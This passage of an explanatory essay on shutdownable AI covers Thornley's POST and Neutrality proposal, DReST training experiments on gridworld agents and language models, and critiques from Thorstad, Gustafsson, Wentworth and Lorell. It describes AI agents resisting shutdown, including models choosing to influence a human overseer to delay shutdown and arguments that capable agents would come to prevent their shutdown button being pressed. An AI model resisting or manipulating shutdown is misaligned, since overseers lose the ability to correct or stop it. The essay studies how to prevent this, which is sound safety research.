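Thornley reached almost the same rule in an earlier version of the theory, the Incomplete Preferences Proposal. There he wanted designers to train agents to satisfy both POST and a second principle, Timestep Dominance. Under this principle, an agent should prefer one lottery to another if the first has at least as high an expected utility given shutdown at each possible time, and a higher one for some of those times. Thornley expected that training agents to satisfy POST would make Timestep Dominance easier to teach. In the newer version, the rule follows from POST and conditions that a competent agent should satisfy anyway, so designers have less to teach.

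Thornley also mentions an unpublished derivation by Sami Petersen, which groups together all trajectories that the agent can compare with one another. The agent prefers one lottery to another if the first is at least as good within each group and better within one. For a POST-agent, lives of different lengths fall into different groups, so Neutrality again follows.

### When resisting costs something

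Neutrality rules out resisting shutdown in any case like the paperclip one. Such cases meet a condition called Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC), which holds when, for every available way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown makes the same lengths of life possible, is at least as good at every length, and is better at one.

Agents usually have more than two options, so the proof needs a rule for choosing among them. Under Thornley's rule, Maximality, the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and it picks at random among the rest. Suppose the paperclip agent could also allow shutdown but waste its first step, making no paperclips in a short life and two in a long one. For each length of life, this is exactly as good as resisting, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice between them. But the agent prefers allowing shutdown without wasting the step to both,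 so it does that. In general, the agent won't resist in a given way if it prefers at least one available way of allowing shutdown.

Thornley argues that ReSIC almost always holds because resisting shutdown takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. Getting its shutdown button pressed would also take resources, so a neutral agent doesn't seek shutdown either.

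Thornley's design, like Holtman's and Hudson's, relies on interference using up resources, and here too the loss can be tiny. When the agent that could give up 1 point to make a press more or less likely maximized expected utility, it left the button alone only if the reward for shutdown was between 7.5 and 12.5. A neutral agent leaves the button alone whatever the reward is, because interfering makes it 1 point worse off whether or not somebody presses the button. If nobody does, for example, it ends up with 9 points rather than 10. It would still leave the button alone if interfering lost it only a thousandth of a point.

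A weak aversion to resisting shutdown can therefore be useful in a neutral agent, even though a large enough gain would outweigh it in an ordinary one. It only has to make resisting slightly worse than some way of allowing shutdown. Thornley's key hypothesis in the earlier version was that some way of allowing shutdown always dominates resisting. He now claims this only for almost all situations, since an agent can sometimes block its shutdown button by accident or have evidence that makes resisting look better for some length of life.

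### Is this a fallacy?

Choosing an option because it is better whatever happens can be a serious mistake when the choice affects what happens. Thorstad compares neutral agents to someone who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes. If he goes to jail for nonpayment, he'll wish he had kept the money, and if he doesn't, he'll be glad he kept it, so he concludes that he's better off not paying either way. His argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad argues that a neutral agent similarly does its best with whatever length of life it gets and ignores that it could make its life longer.

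Thornley discusses a similar case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. You'd rather have kept the $10 whether you come back to an intact windshield or a smashed one. But you should pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely.

The payment is worthwhile because you'd rather pay and have an intact windshield than keep the $10 and have a smashed one. If the car were on its way to the scrapyard and you didn't care about the windshield, you'd keep the money. Similarly, the paperclip agent doesn't prefer ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩, which it might get by resisting, to ⟨1, shutdown⟩, which it would probably get by allowing shutdown, so it isn't overlooking anything it values.

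This answers the charge that the agent reasons badly by its own standards. Its users may still prefer that it have a longer life with more paperclips, and from their point of view the agent does resemble the tax-dodger. Thorstad's objection is therefore better understood as describing a disadvantage of neutrality for users than as identifying a flaw in the proof.

A harder problem is that having no preference between two lives is not yet a reason to allow shutdown. Imagine a committee whose members all want more paperclips but disagree about living longer. For every possible number, such as 100, one member adds that many points to any two-step life and another deducts that many. The committee prefers one option to another only if all its members do, and otherwise it picks at random. This resembles the model that gave each ice cream flavor two scores, but with many more scores.

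The committee satisfies POST. Between two lives of the same length, the bonus cancels out and everyone agrees. Between a short life and a long one, some members always favor each. But now offer it the choice between allowing and resisting shutdown:

- A member who adds nothing for a longer life scores allowing at 1.2 and resisting at 1.8.
- A member who deducts 1 point for a two-step life scores allowing at 1.1 and resisting at 0.9.

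A committee whose members disagree about which length of life is better will sometimes give up a paperclip to resist shutdown. If its members disagreed as strongly about ice cream flavors, it would also sometimes bribe the seller to change which flavor it was likely to get. Both choices violate the principle against costly shifts, which says that an agent with no preference between two options won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. A neutral agent follows this principle.

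The principle is therefore as important to the proposal as POST, and it is less obvious that every competent agent would satisfy it. The committee's choices are unusual, but they follow a consistent rule. Thornley's argument from training seems stronger than his argument from competence, because designers can watch for an agent that gives something up to change odds it shouldn't care about, and train it to stop. They would have to include choices between lives of different lengths in that training, since an agent might learn not to bribe baristas and still behave like the committee when the choice is about shutdown.

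### Planning ahead

Neutrality doesn't stop an agent from giving up something now for a benefit later, as Thornley shows with a case he calls Exploit or Invest. An agent that never did this would be safe but not very useful. In the case, an agent's goal is to increase its user's bank balance. It can exploit, which earns $1 at the first step and nothing at the second, or invest, which earns nothing at the first and $3 at the second. Either way, there is a 1% chance of shutdown before the second step.

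| Choice | Life of one step | Life of two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | $1 | $1 |
| Invest | $0 | $3 |

Exploiting is better if the life is short and investing is better if it is long. Neither is at least as good at both lengths, so Neutrality doesn't tell the agent which to choose. To settle such cases, Thornley extends it to *Neutrality+*. The agent prefers *X* to *Y* whenever they are same-length lotteries with a finite number of possible lengths and

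Σ *uₗ*(*Xₗ*) > Σ *uₗ*(*Yₗ*).

Here *Xₗ* is what the agent gets from *X* if its life has length *l*, *uₗ* is its utility function for lives of that length, and Σ sums over all possible lengths. If one dollar is worth one unit of utility at either length, exploiting scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would first multiply each *uₗ*(*Xₗ*) by the probability of that length given *X*. Cullen and colleagues describe Neutrality+ as a variant of expected utility with these probabilities removed. The agent still uses ordinary probabilities for everything else, such as whether an investment will pay off in a life of a given length. In the paperclip case, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2, so Neutrality+ gives the same answer as Neutrality.

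### Comparing gains at different lengths

The formula adds utilities from lives of different lengths, but it compares only the size of improvements to those lives, so it doesn't bring back the comparison that POST rules out. The agent can treat an extra dollar in a short life as just as important as an extra dollar in a long one without preferring either life to the other.

For lives of any one length, Thornley assumes that the agent has complete preferences and satisfies the other standard axioms of expected utility. This gives a utility function for each length, but each has its own arbitrary scale. To connect them he uses a method inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which he calls the Ramsey Yardstick. Designers present the agent with two lotteries, each with a 50% chance of a short life and a 50% chance of a long one:

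- **Early:** $1 in the short life, or nothing in the long one.
- **Late:** nothing in the short life, or $1 in the long one.

If the agent is indifferent between Early and Late, a dollar counts equally at both lengths. To make the agent indifferent, the designers first train it to choose between the two at random. Random choice shows a lack of preference, but this could be a preferential gap rather than indifference. So they also train the agent to choose Early reliably when its prize rises to $2, and to respond in the same way to other improvements and losses. Thornley proves that, given Transitivity and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, one pair of lotteries between which the agent is indifferent fixes the relative scale for all lotteries over those two lengths.

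The proof of Neutrality+ then combines the yardstick with Neutrality. In Exploit or Invest, it works like this:

1. Take a lottery with equal chances of each length that gives $0 in the short life and $2.40 in the long one. Investing gives as much in the short life and more in the long one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers investing.
2. Move $1.20 from the long life to the short one, so that the lottery gives $1.20 in both. By the yardstick, the agent is indifferent to this change.
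3. The new lottery gives more than exploiting does at both lengths. By Neutrality, the agent prefers it to exploiting.
4. By Transitivity, the agent prefers investing to exploiting.

When there are more than two possible lengths, Thornley repeats the second step until the new lottery is at least as good as the rejected option at every length and better at one or more. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries lets him adjust the lottery at two lengths at a time without changing it at the others.

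The agent can have complete preferences over every choice it faces in practice, if those choices are all between same-length lotteries. Designers create the preferential gaps between lives of different lengths in training, where they can offer the agent lives whose lengths are certain. When the agent is in use, the only effect of these gaps is that it ignores how likely each length is.

### How such an agent plans

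An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ acts like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. Thornley compares it to a person who is sure that nothing she does will change her chance of dying at any moment. If that chance were small, she would still save money and start long projects, but she wouldn't spend anything on trying to live longer. This doesn't require deceiving the agent, which can know that cutting the shutdown cable would keep it running and still not prefer to run longer.

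POST also lets designers give the agent almost any preferences between lives of the same length, as long as it doesn't value resisting shutdown for its own sake. That is why Thornley tests the safety argument on an agent that cares only about paperclips. If the argument works, designers who get the goal wrong can switch the agent off and train it again.

Designers can also decide how far ahead the agent plans. If they want it to act as though short lives were half as likely as long ones, they set the scales so that an extra dollar in a short life counts as much as an extra 50 cents in a long one. In Exploit or Invest, an agent that gives the short life a weight of 0.9 and the long life a weight of 0.1 scores exploiting at 1 and investing at 0.3, so it takes the dollar now. Thornley counts this control over planning as an advantage over compensation, which led Holtman's factory agent to build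 a petrol line it would never use.

The advantage is partial because the weights stay fixed whatever the agent learns. Suppose the owner announces that she will almost certainly press the button before the second step. An agent with equal weights still scores investing at 3 and exploiting at 2, so it invests and probably earns nothing. It avoids Holtman's kind of waste only if its designers' guess about how long it will run is roughly right.

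## Training agents to be neutral about length, and what it costs

Thornley's argument depends on an agent that chooses at random between a short life and a long one, but reliably makes the most of whichever it gets. Ordinary training by reward won't produce such an agent, because if long lives bring more reward, the agent soon chooses them every time. DReST instead gives less reward for a length the more often the agent has already chosen it.

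### How the reward works

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested DReST on simulated agents that move around a small grid, collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. An agent plays the same grid many times in a row. Each play is a *mini-episode*, and the whole series is a *meta-episode*. When the agent picks up a coin of value *c*, its reward is

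λ^(*n* − *E*/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

- λ (lambda) is a constant between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.
- *n* is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the series that had the length the agent has chosen this time.
- *E* is the number of earlier mini-episodes of any length.
- *k* is the number of lengths available.
- *m* is the most the agent could collect in a life of the length it has chosen.

If the agent had split its choices evenly, each length would have come up *E*/*k* times, so the exponent measures how far the chosen length's count is above that number. Because λ is less than 1, a positive exponent shrinks the reward and a negative one enlarges it.

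Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has played three short mini-episodes and one long one. An even split would be two of each.

| Next life | *n* | *E*/*k* | Exponent | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Long | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1.11 |

A long life now pays about 23% more than another short one. After an even split, both factors would be 1.

Dividing by *m* stops the longer life from being more rewarding in itself. If the best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short life and 3 in a long one, collecting it earns 1 point in either life, before the factor applies. The agent still earns more by collecting the better coin within a given length, so training encourages preferences between lives of the same length.

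### Why the agent must not see its record

The method works only if the agent can't tell which mini-episode it is in or what it chose before. The shortest possible series, with two mini-episodes, shows why. The factor in the first is always 1. In the second, with λ at 0.9, it is 0.949 if the agent repeats its first choice and 1.054 if it switches. If the agent always collects the best coin, its expected total depends on how it chooses lengths:

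- Always choose the same length: 1.949.
- Toss a fair coin each time: 2.001.
- Remember the first choice and switch: 2.054.

Choosing between short and long lives at random earns more reward than always choosing the same length, but alternating between them earns even more. An agent that could see its past choices would therefore learn to alternate instead of choosing at random. After a short life it would reliably choose a long one, which counts as preferring the long one on Thornley's behavioral definition.

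Thornley and colleagues prevent this by showing the agent only its position and which coins and buttons are left on the grid. Every mini-episode then starts out looking the same, so the agent has to use the same probabilities each time. They prove that in any series of two or more mini-episodes, a policy that maximizes expected reward chooses each available length equally often and collects as much as possible at each. Developers training agents that keep notes between sessions would have to withhold those notes during this part of the training.

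If λ is very close to 1, the agent has little reason to vary its choices, but a lower λ can produce extreme rewards that make learning unstable. Suppose an agent has chosen the short life 31 times in a row. With λ at 0.9, its reward for the next life is multiplied by 0.2 if that life is short and by 5.1 if it is long. With λ at 0.8, these factors become 0.03 and 32.

The learning algorithm also matters, because standard methods that estimate the value of each action and then take the best one can't learn to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues instead used REINFORCE, which adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly.

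### Two measures

To check whether training has worked, Thornley and colleagues score an agent on two measures, one for each half of POST. They write the names in capitals to distinguish them from the ordinary words. The first is

USEFULNESS = Σ Pr(*l*) × E(*C* | *l*) / max E(*C* | *l*).

Here Pr(*l*) is the probability that the agent's life has length *l*, E(*C* | *l*) is the expected value of the coins it collects in a life of that length, and the maximum is the highest such value any policy could achieve. The sum runs over all lengths. Suppose an agent chooses each of two lengths half the time. In short lives it collects the most valuable coin, and in long lives it collects a coin value of 2 out of a possible 3. Its USEFULNESS is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 2/3) ≈ 0.83.

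The second measure is the *entropy* of the agent's choice of length, a standard measure of how unpredictable something is:

NEUTRALITY = −Σ Pr(*l*) × log₂ Pr(*l*).

With two lengths it runs from 0 to 1, but not in proportion to how even the choices are:

| Split between two lengths | NEUTRALITY |
|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1 |
| 79–21 | 0.74 |
| 89–11 | 0.5 |
| 97–3 | 0.19 |
| 100–0 | 0 |

An agent with a middling score can therefore still lean strongly toward one length. The NEUTRALITY score is also distinct from the condition called Neutrality, which an agent could violate while scoring 1.

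### The first gridworlds

In Thornley and colleagues' main example, a mini-episode lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short mini-episode and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins, each for 131,072 mini-episodes.

The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button and then took the coin worth 3. They averaged 0.20 for NEUTRALITY and 0.94 for USEFULNESS. The DReST agents pressed the button about half the time, and took the coin worth 3 when they pressed it and the one worth 2 when they didn't. They scored 0.99 for NEUTRALITY and 0.90 for USEFULNESS. They also learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, because each mini-episode trains neutrality and usefulness at once.

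These very simple agents each stored their behavior in a lookup table with a separate entry for every situation, and Thornley and colleagues trained new agents for each of their nine grids. The results confirm that the reward has the effect the theorem predicts, but these agents can't apply what they have learned to a grid they haven't seen.

Thornley and colleagues also tested the case where designers don't know *m*, which is likely for any realistic task. They left out the division and varied the value of the long life's coin while keeping the short life's at 1. With λ at 0.9, NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 when the long life's coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. So designers can misjudge the relative value of the two lives by a factor of ten and still get an agent that chooses each at least about one time in nine. Lowering λ widens the range. But a month of an agent's work could easily be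 worth more than ten times an hour of it, so designers would still need a rough estimate.

### From random choice to leaving the button alone

An agent that chooses randomly between lengths isn't yet safe, because it might still give something up to change the odds of each length. Thornley and colleagues also argue that a competent agent wouldn't do this.

Suppose that in half of the situations an agent faces, it can choose freely between a short and a long life, and it decides by tossing a fair coin. In the other half, a machine tosses the coin, but the agent can pay a dollar to raise the chance of a long life from 50% to 60%. If it pays, 55% of its lives are long overall. It could have got the same result without paying by choosing the long life 60% of the time when the choice was free. Thornley and colleagues prove a general version of this result and call the policy that pays *dominated*.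 They argue that training tends to remove dominated policies.

The argument fits poorly with another claim by Thornley and colleagues. It requires that the agent can sometimes choose between lives of different lengths without giving anything up, but they say a competent agent in the real world never has such a choice. Outside training, then, there may be no random choice whose odds the agent can change without a sacrifice, and giving something up for better odds needn't be wasteful in this sense. The argument is stronger as a prediction about training that includes both kinds of choice. Otherwise, the step from random choice to Neutrality depends on how training generalizes, which experiments can test.

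### Grids the agents hadn't seen

In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues studied the question with neural networks instead of lookup tables. They made 976 small training grids by reflecting, rotating and shifting 34 originals, then tested the agents on grids with different layouts. They used two common learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained five agents for each combination of algorithm and reward. The table gives the averages.

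| Agent | NEUTRALITY, new grids | USEFULNESS, new grids | USEFULNESS, training grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 | 0.947 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 | 0.886 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 | 0.911 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 | 0.921 |

The DReST agents still chose lengths randomly on new grids, though less evenly than in training. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score 0.75 for NEUTRALITY. More varied training made their choices on new grids more even. In shorter runs with PPO, agents trained on only the 34 original grids scored 0.52 for NEUTRALITY on new ones, while agents trained on all 976 scored 0.81.

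Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected the DReST agents to collect coins better on the new grids. They suggest that choosing randomly kept these agents from memorizing the training grids, as other ways of adding randomness to training do. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that DReST makes agents more capable in general. The researchers tried 48 combinations of training settings for the PPO agents with DReST and only 18 for those with the ordinary reward. With more tuning or another kind of added randomness, an ordinary agent might have done as well.

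### Language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the coin problem. Each prompt offered options such as pressing the delay button and taking the more valuable coin, or leaving the button alone and taking the less valuable one. On 1,000 new prompts, with coins worth more than any in training, a model trained with the ordinary reward always chose the long life and the best coin available in it. In one count, the DReST model chose the long life 436 times and the short life 564 times, always with the best coin available for that length.

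The model had learned to vary its choice, but its explanations didn't show why. It gave its answer first and a reason afterward, and the reasons didn't mention a lack of preference. Given the same prompt, it sometimes said that the button gave access to a more valuable coin and sometimes that pressing it brought no immediate advantage.

A further test more closely resembled resisting shutdown. The model was told that a human overseer would probably shut it down early, and that it could influence the overseer to shut it down later. Influencing the overseer would leave it with fewer coins whether shutdown came early or late, but with slightly more on average (24.5 rather than 23.5 in the example prompt), because late shutdown brought more coins and would become more likely. The ordinary model influenced the overseer in 91% of cases and the DReST model in 47%.

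That large drop is weak evidence for Neutrality. A neutral agent would never have influenced the overseer, and a model that had learned to answer at random would have done so about half the time.

Cullen and colleagues published a stronger test in June 2026. They trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about everyday work. In one prompt, the model has to write a policy memo. It can keep the default shutdown time and produce a memo that scores 7 or 6 out of 10, or ask for more time and produce one that scores 10 or 8. DReST rewards it for choosing at random between the 7 and the 10, and for avoiding the 6 and the 8.

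The researchers then gave the models 500 prompts in which the length of the model's life was uncertain, a kind of choice that the training had not included. For example, a model drafting a speech for a mayor can leave the odds of shutdown alone or spend some time changing them:

| Choice | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 4 (60%) | 9 (40%) | 6.0 |
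| Change the odds | 3 (30%) | 8 (70%) | 6.5 |

A model that maximizes its expected score changes the odds, while a neutral model leaves them alone because its speech is then better whenever shutdown comes. Cullen and colleagues recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer. The first column of results below comes from separate prompts like the memo example, on kinds of work that did not appear in the models' training.

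| Model | NEUTRALITY | Average probability of changing the odds | Prompts where changing them was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.009 | 0.620 | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.998 | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before training | 0.709 | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.999 | 0.227 | 0.0% |

Training on choices between lives of known length made both models less likely to interfere when the length was uncertain, as Thornley's theory predicts. Randomness alone can't explain these results, because it would have moved both models' probability of interfering toward 0.5. Qwen's fell well below 0.5, and Llama's, which started below 0.5, fell further.

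Both models still fall well short of Neutrality, which requires a model to reliably leave the odds alone. How much this matters depends on how people run the model. A model that always gives its most likely answer almost never interferes. When answers are picked according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, Qwen interferes about three times in ten. Given five separate opportunities, it would have about an 83% chance of interfering at least once. On Thornley's behavioral definition, a model that interferes three times in ten has no preference either way.

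Three sets of control prompts help show what each model had learned. Changing the odds improved the score at both lengths in the first set, so a neutral agent should do it. It made no difference at either length in the second set and lowered the score at both in the third. Qwen tended to change the odds in the first set, split almost evenly in the second and tended not to change them in the third, which is roughly the pattern the theory calls for. Llama tended not to change the odds even when doing so improved its score at both lengths. It seems to have learned a broader tendency not to interfere with shutdown, which may be safe but isn't what the theory describes.

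The June comparison also has no models trained on the same prompts with an ordinary reward, so some of the change could come from general practice with such questions. Answering a multiple-choice question about a shutdown is also very different from carrying out a task for hours while able to prevent a shutdown. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents and environments are simple, and plan tests in which models operate a computer.

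They suggest that AI companies could use the method in their existing training environments. A company would give the agent a visible way to change how long it runs, such as stopping early, asking for more time or spending resources to stay on, and then apply the DReST factor to its usual reward.

Thornley hopes that neutrality about length will avoid the problems he sees in training complex traits, since it is simple and anyone can count how many steps an agent ran for. Cullen and colleagues have not yet compared how well it and other traits carry over to new situations. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang (2026) found that another trained safeguard, caution learned at low stakes, can extend to astronomically high ones, but too inconsistently to rely on.

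### The price of not caring about length

A DReST agent has to play each grid 32 times in a row, while an ordinary agent can spend that time on new grids. This repetition could have slowed training, but it did no visible harm in the April grid experiments. Within the first 10 million of 100 million training steps, the DReST agents were already doing better on new grids than the ordinary agents. However, the small Llama model trained with DReST took considerably longer than its ordinary counterpart to reach full USEFULNESS.

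Thorstad objects instead to what the trained agent fails to do. He describes a grid with two coins, where the agent runs for two steps, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button and use the extra time to collect both coins. A DReST agent chooses at random between the two lengths, so it often stops with a coin still on the grid. Yet both agents get the maximum USEFULNESS score, because each collects as much as it can in the length of run it chose.

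Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, because the agent would still choose at random however many extra coins the longer life offered. Suppose the two-step life is worth 1 coin and a DReST agent splits its choices evenly. The agent loses half a coin on average if the five-step life is worth 2 coins, and 500 coins on average if it is worth 1,001.

In this example, the agent loses less than half of what it could have collected, but only because there are two lengths. If it had a hundred lengths to choose from and only the longest gave it enough time to finish a job, it would finish one time in a hundred.

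Cullen and colleagues accept that USEFULNESS is not what people normally mean by the word. They write that the expected number of coins would be a better match, but an agent could do well on that measure only by reliably choosing the longer life, which would violate POST. Thorstad reads this as compromising on competence for the sake of safety, which seems fair. The same compromise appears in the memo prompts, where a model that splits its choices evenly between a 7 and a 10 averages 8.5, when it could have scored 10 every time by asking for more time.

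Thornley's reply to the worry about random resistance also applies here. A deployed agent is never certain how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries and needn't choose between them at random.

This answers part of Thorstad's objection. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ won't abandon a long project halfway because of a coin toss. It plans for both early and late shutdown, and if people leave it running, it can use all the time it gets. When the agent can't control how long it runs, or when people set that length sensibly, neutrality about length may have little downside.

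The reply doesn't help when a longer life depends on the agent's own effort. Change Thorstad's grid so that pressing the button makes a five-step life very likely instead of certain, and so that pressing it uses up time in which the agent could have collected one coin:

| Choice | Two-step life | Five-step life | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 (99%) | 101 (1%) | 2 |
| Press the button | 0 (1%) | 100 (99%) | 99 |

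Leaving the button alone yields one more coin at each length, so a neutral agent never presses it and collects 2 coins on average. If pressing had led to the long life for certain and leaving it to the short one, a POST-agent would have chosen between them with equal probability and averaged about 50. Under uncertainty, the agent no longer chooses at random, but it gives up the longer life every time. Adding coins to the five-step life can make the loss arbitrarily large, so Thorstad's point about unlimited losses still holds despite the reply.

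A neutral agent probably cannot avoid this loss, because the indifference that makes it pass up 97 coins here also stops it from cutting the shutdown cable when that would bring 97 more paperclips. Under the proposal, people decide how long the agent runs, so they can arrange a longer run if they know it would be worth 97 coins.

The loss is therefore worst when only the agent knows what more time would achieve. Suppose it is working on a rented server that switches off at midnight, and it needs one more hour to finish. An ordinary assistant would email its owner to ask for an extension, but a neutral agent that cares only about the job won't if writing the email takes even a moment away from its work.

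Designers could reduce this problem by also training the agent to value keeping its owner informed, however long it runs. The agent would then have a reason to report that the job needs another hour, and little reason to exaggerate, since it doesn't care about getting the hour. The owner could then decide whether to allow it. Cullen and colleagues plan to train agents for Neutrality and measure how much they achieve overall, without adjusting for length. This would give a first estimate of how much Neutrality reduces what agents achieve, outside examples built to make the loss large or small.

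## Whether an agent would keep its incomplete preferences

Thornley proposes training an agent to have no preference between short and long lives, which helps only if the agent stays that way. Critics argue that it wouldn't, because an agent with such preferential gaps can lose out in a series of trades, and a capable agent would form the missing preferences to protect itself. It would then prefer some long lives to some short ones, and would again have a reason to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed.

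Arguments of this type, called coherence arguments, are meant to show that an agent must either act as if it maximized a utility function or give up something it wants and get nothing in return.

### The money pump

Suppose the paperclip agent is going to have a short life in which it makes four paperclips. A trader offers it a long life with five instead. The agent has no preference between the two, so it might accept. The trader then offers to swap the long life for a short one with three paperclips. The agent has no preference here either, so it might accept again. It now has a short life with three paperclips, although it could have kept the one with four by refusing both offers.

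Philosophers call such a series a money pump. As Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), this one is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the agent can refuse at each step. If it accepts the first offer and refuses the second, the trader has only swapped one life for another. The agent can also protect itself by refusing the first offer, because accepting can't lead to anything it prefers to a short life with four paperclips and might lead to a short life with three. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this precaution.

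However, a cautious agent loses out in a longer series of offers. Suppose the agent again starts with a short life and four paperclips, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short life, 3 paperclips | Gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Short life, 2 paperclips | Gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Long life, 5 paperclips | Gets offer 4 |
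| 4 | Long life, 4 paperclips | Keeps short life, 4 paperclips |

The agent works backward from the last offer:

1. At offer 4, it has no preference, so it might accept or refuse.
2. At offer 3, refusing might leave it with a long life and four paperclips, which is worse than the five on offer. Refusing can't lead to anything it prefers to those five, so it would accept.
3. At offer 2, it is therefore choosing between a short life with two paperclips and a long life with five. It has no preference, so it might accept.
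4. At offer 1, refusing might leave it with a short life and two paperclips, and can't lead to anything it prefers to a short life with three. So it accepts.

The agent ends up with three paperclips when it could have kept four by refusing every offer. Gustafsson adds that a trader could repeat the scheme until the agent had lost a large sum.

The argument relies on several principles. The most important here is Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what an agent should choose depends only on what it can still get, not on what it has already turned down. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, so he considers it irrelevant whether an agent is likely to meet such a trader. But that likelihood matters to an engineer, because an agent that never meets one has little practical reason to change.

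### The pizza contract

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that gaps in an agent's preferences harm it even when no trader sets out to exploit them. Wentworth had earlier defended incomplete preferences as harmless, but Nate Soares, lead author on *Corrigibility*, persuaded him otherwise.

Their model treats an agent with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both of them prefer the new one. These are their utilities:

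| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they sometimes get stuck with mushroom. They can do better by signing a contract in which each gives up his veto. To keep the contract fair, they let each promise take effect only with some probability, set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

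Suppose that without the contract, John and David end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. With the contract, mushroom falls to 20% and pepperoni rises to 50%. John's average utility rises from 2.1 to 2.2, and David's from 2.0 to 2.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any system with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to commit in advance to a complete ranking.

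For an agent with a shutdown button, mushroom corresponds to a long life with one paperclip, pepperoni to a long life with two, and anchovy to a short life. After the contract, the agent prefers a long life with two paperclips to a short life, and a short life to a long life with one. It therefore has a reason to get the button pressed when its prospects are poor and to prevent it from being pressed when they are good.

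Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch. They acknowledge that it is odd for John and David to ignore the future when they trade but think about it carefully when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could still describe a short-sighted agent whose preferences a designer or a training process has optimized beforehand.

### Making a plan and keeping to it

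In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley replied to the general argument. Theorems show that an agent with certain properties acts as if it maximized expected utility, but no theorem shows that a capable agent will have those properties. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that it will, but they rely on further assumptions that may be false.

For example, they assume that the agent doesn't follow a simple policy Thornley suggests, which is never to settle for something it likes less than an option it turned down. An agent with this policy might swap its short life with four paperclips for the long life with five, but it would then refuse the short life with three.

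In his response to Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley extends this to a rule he calls Caprice. The agent considers whole series of trades, rejects any that lead to a worse result than another available series, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Under this rule, John and David would give up their mushroom pizza without any contract if they could see that anchovy would later get them pepperoni.

Philosophers call it *resolute choice* when an agent makes a plan and sticks to it. Resolute choice also protects the agent from the trader who makes four offers. The agent plans at the start to refuse them all, so it keeps its short life with four paperclips when the last offer comes. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required agents to stick to their plans whenever they don't prefer to deviate, but he doesn't see why it would. The agent originally ruled out the long life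 with four paperclips because a long life with five was available. That better option is gone by the last offer, so nothing seems wrong with taking the long life with four.

Thornley answers that designers only need resolute choice to be possible, not rational, and that agents can clearly make plans and stick to them. This is a good answer for an engineer, but it means training must also instill the habit of sticking to plans, since an agent without that habit could still lose out.

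Thornley also argues that an agent would have no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. An agent that foresees the trades can avoid the loss, and one that doesn't foresee them won't know what it missed. This argument is weaker when training makes the change, because training can alter a short-sighted agent without the agent noticing. Thornley concedes that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid.

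He points out, though, that filling a gap may not help even a short-sighted agent. Suppose it has to choose between A and B. In some situations choosing A means missing a better version of A later, and in others choosing B means missing a better version of B. If the two situations are equally likely and the agent chooses A with probability *p*, its chance of missing out is

0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5,

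whatever *p* is. If the first situation has a 60% chance, always choosing B cuts the agent's chance of missing out to 40%. Foresight could cut it to zero. So developers who want to prevent such losses have more to gain from teaching the agent to plan than from filling its gaps.

### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, set out to prove that agents with gaps can avoid these losses. He calls an agent *invulnerable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain by choice. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, works roughly as follows:

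1. Consider every plan that is still available.
2. Remove any plan that is worse than another, and then any plan that is exactly as good as a removed one.
3. Among the rest, remove any plan that was worse than another when the agent could still have chosen differently.
4. Follow any plan that remains.

The third step makes the agent refuse the short life with three paperclips after it has turned down the one with four. This step only breaks ties, so the agent never has to choose an option it likes less than another available one.

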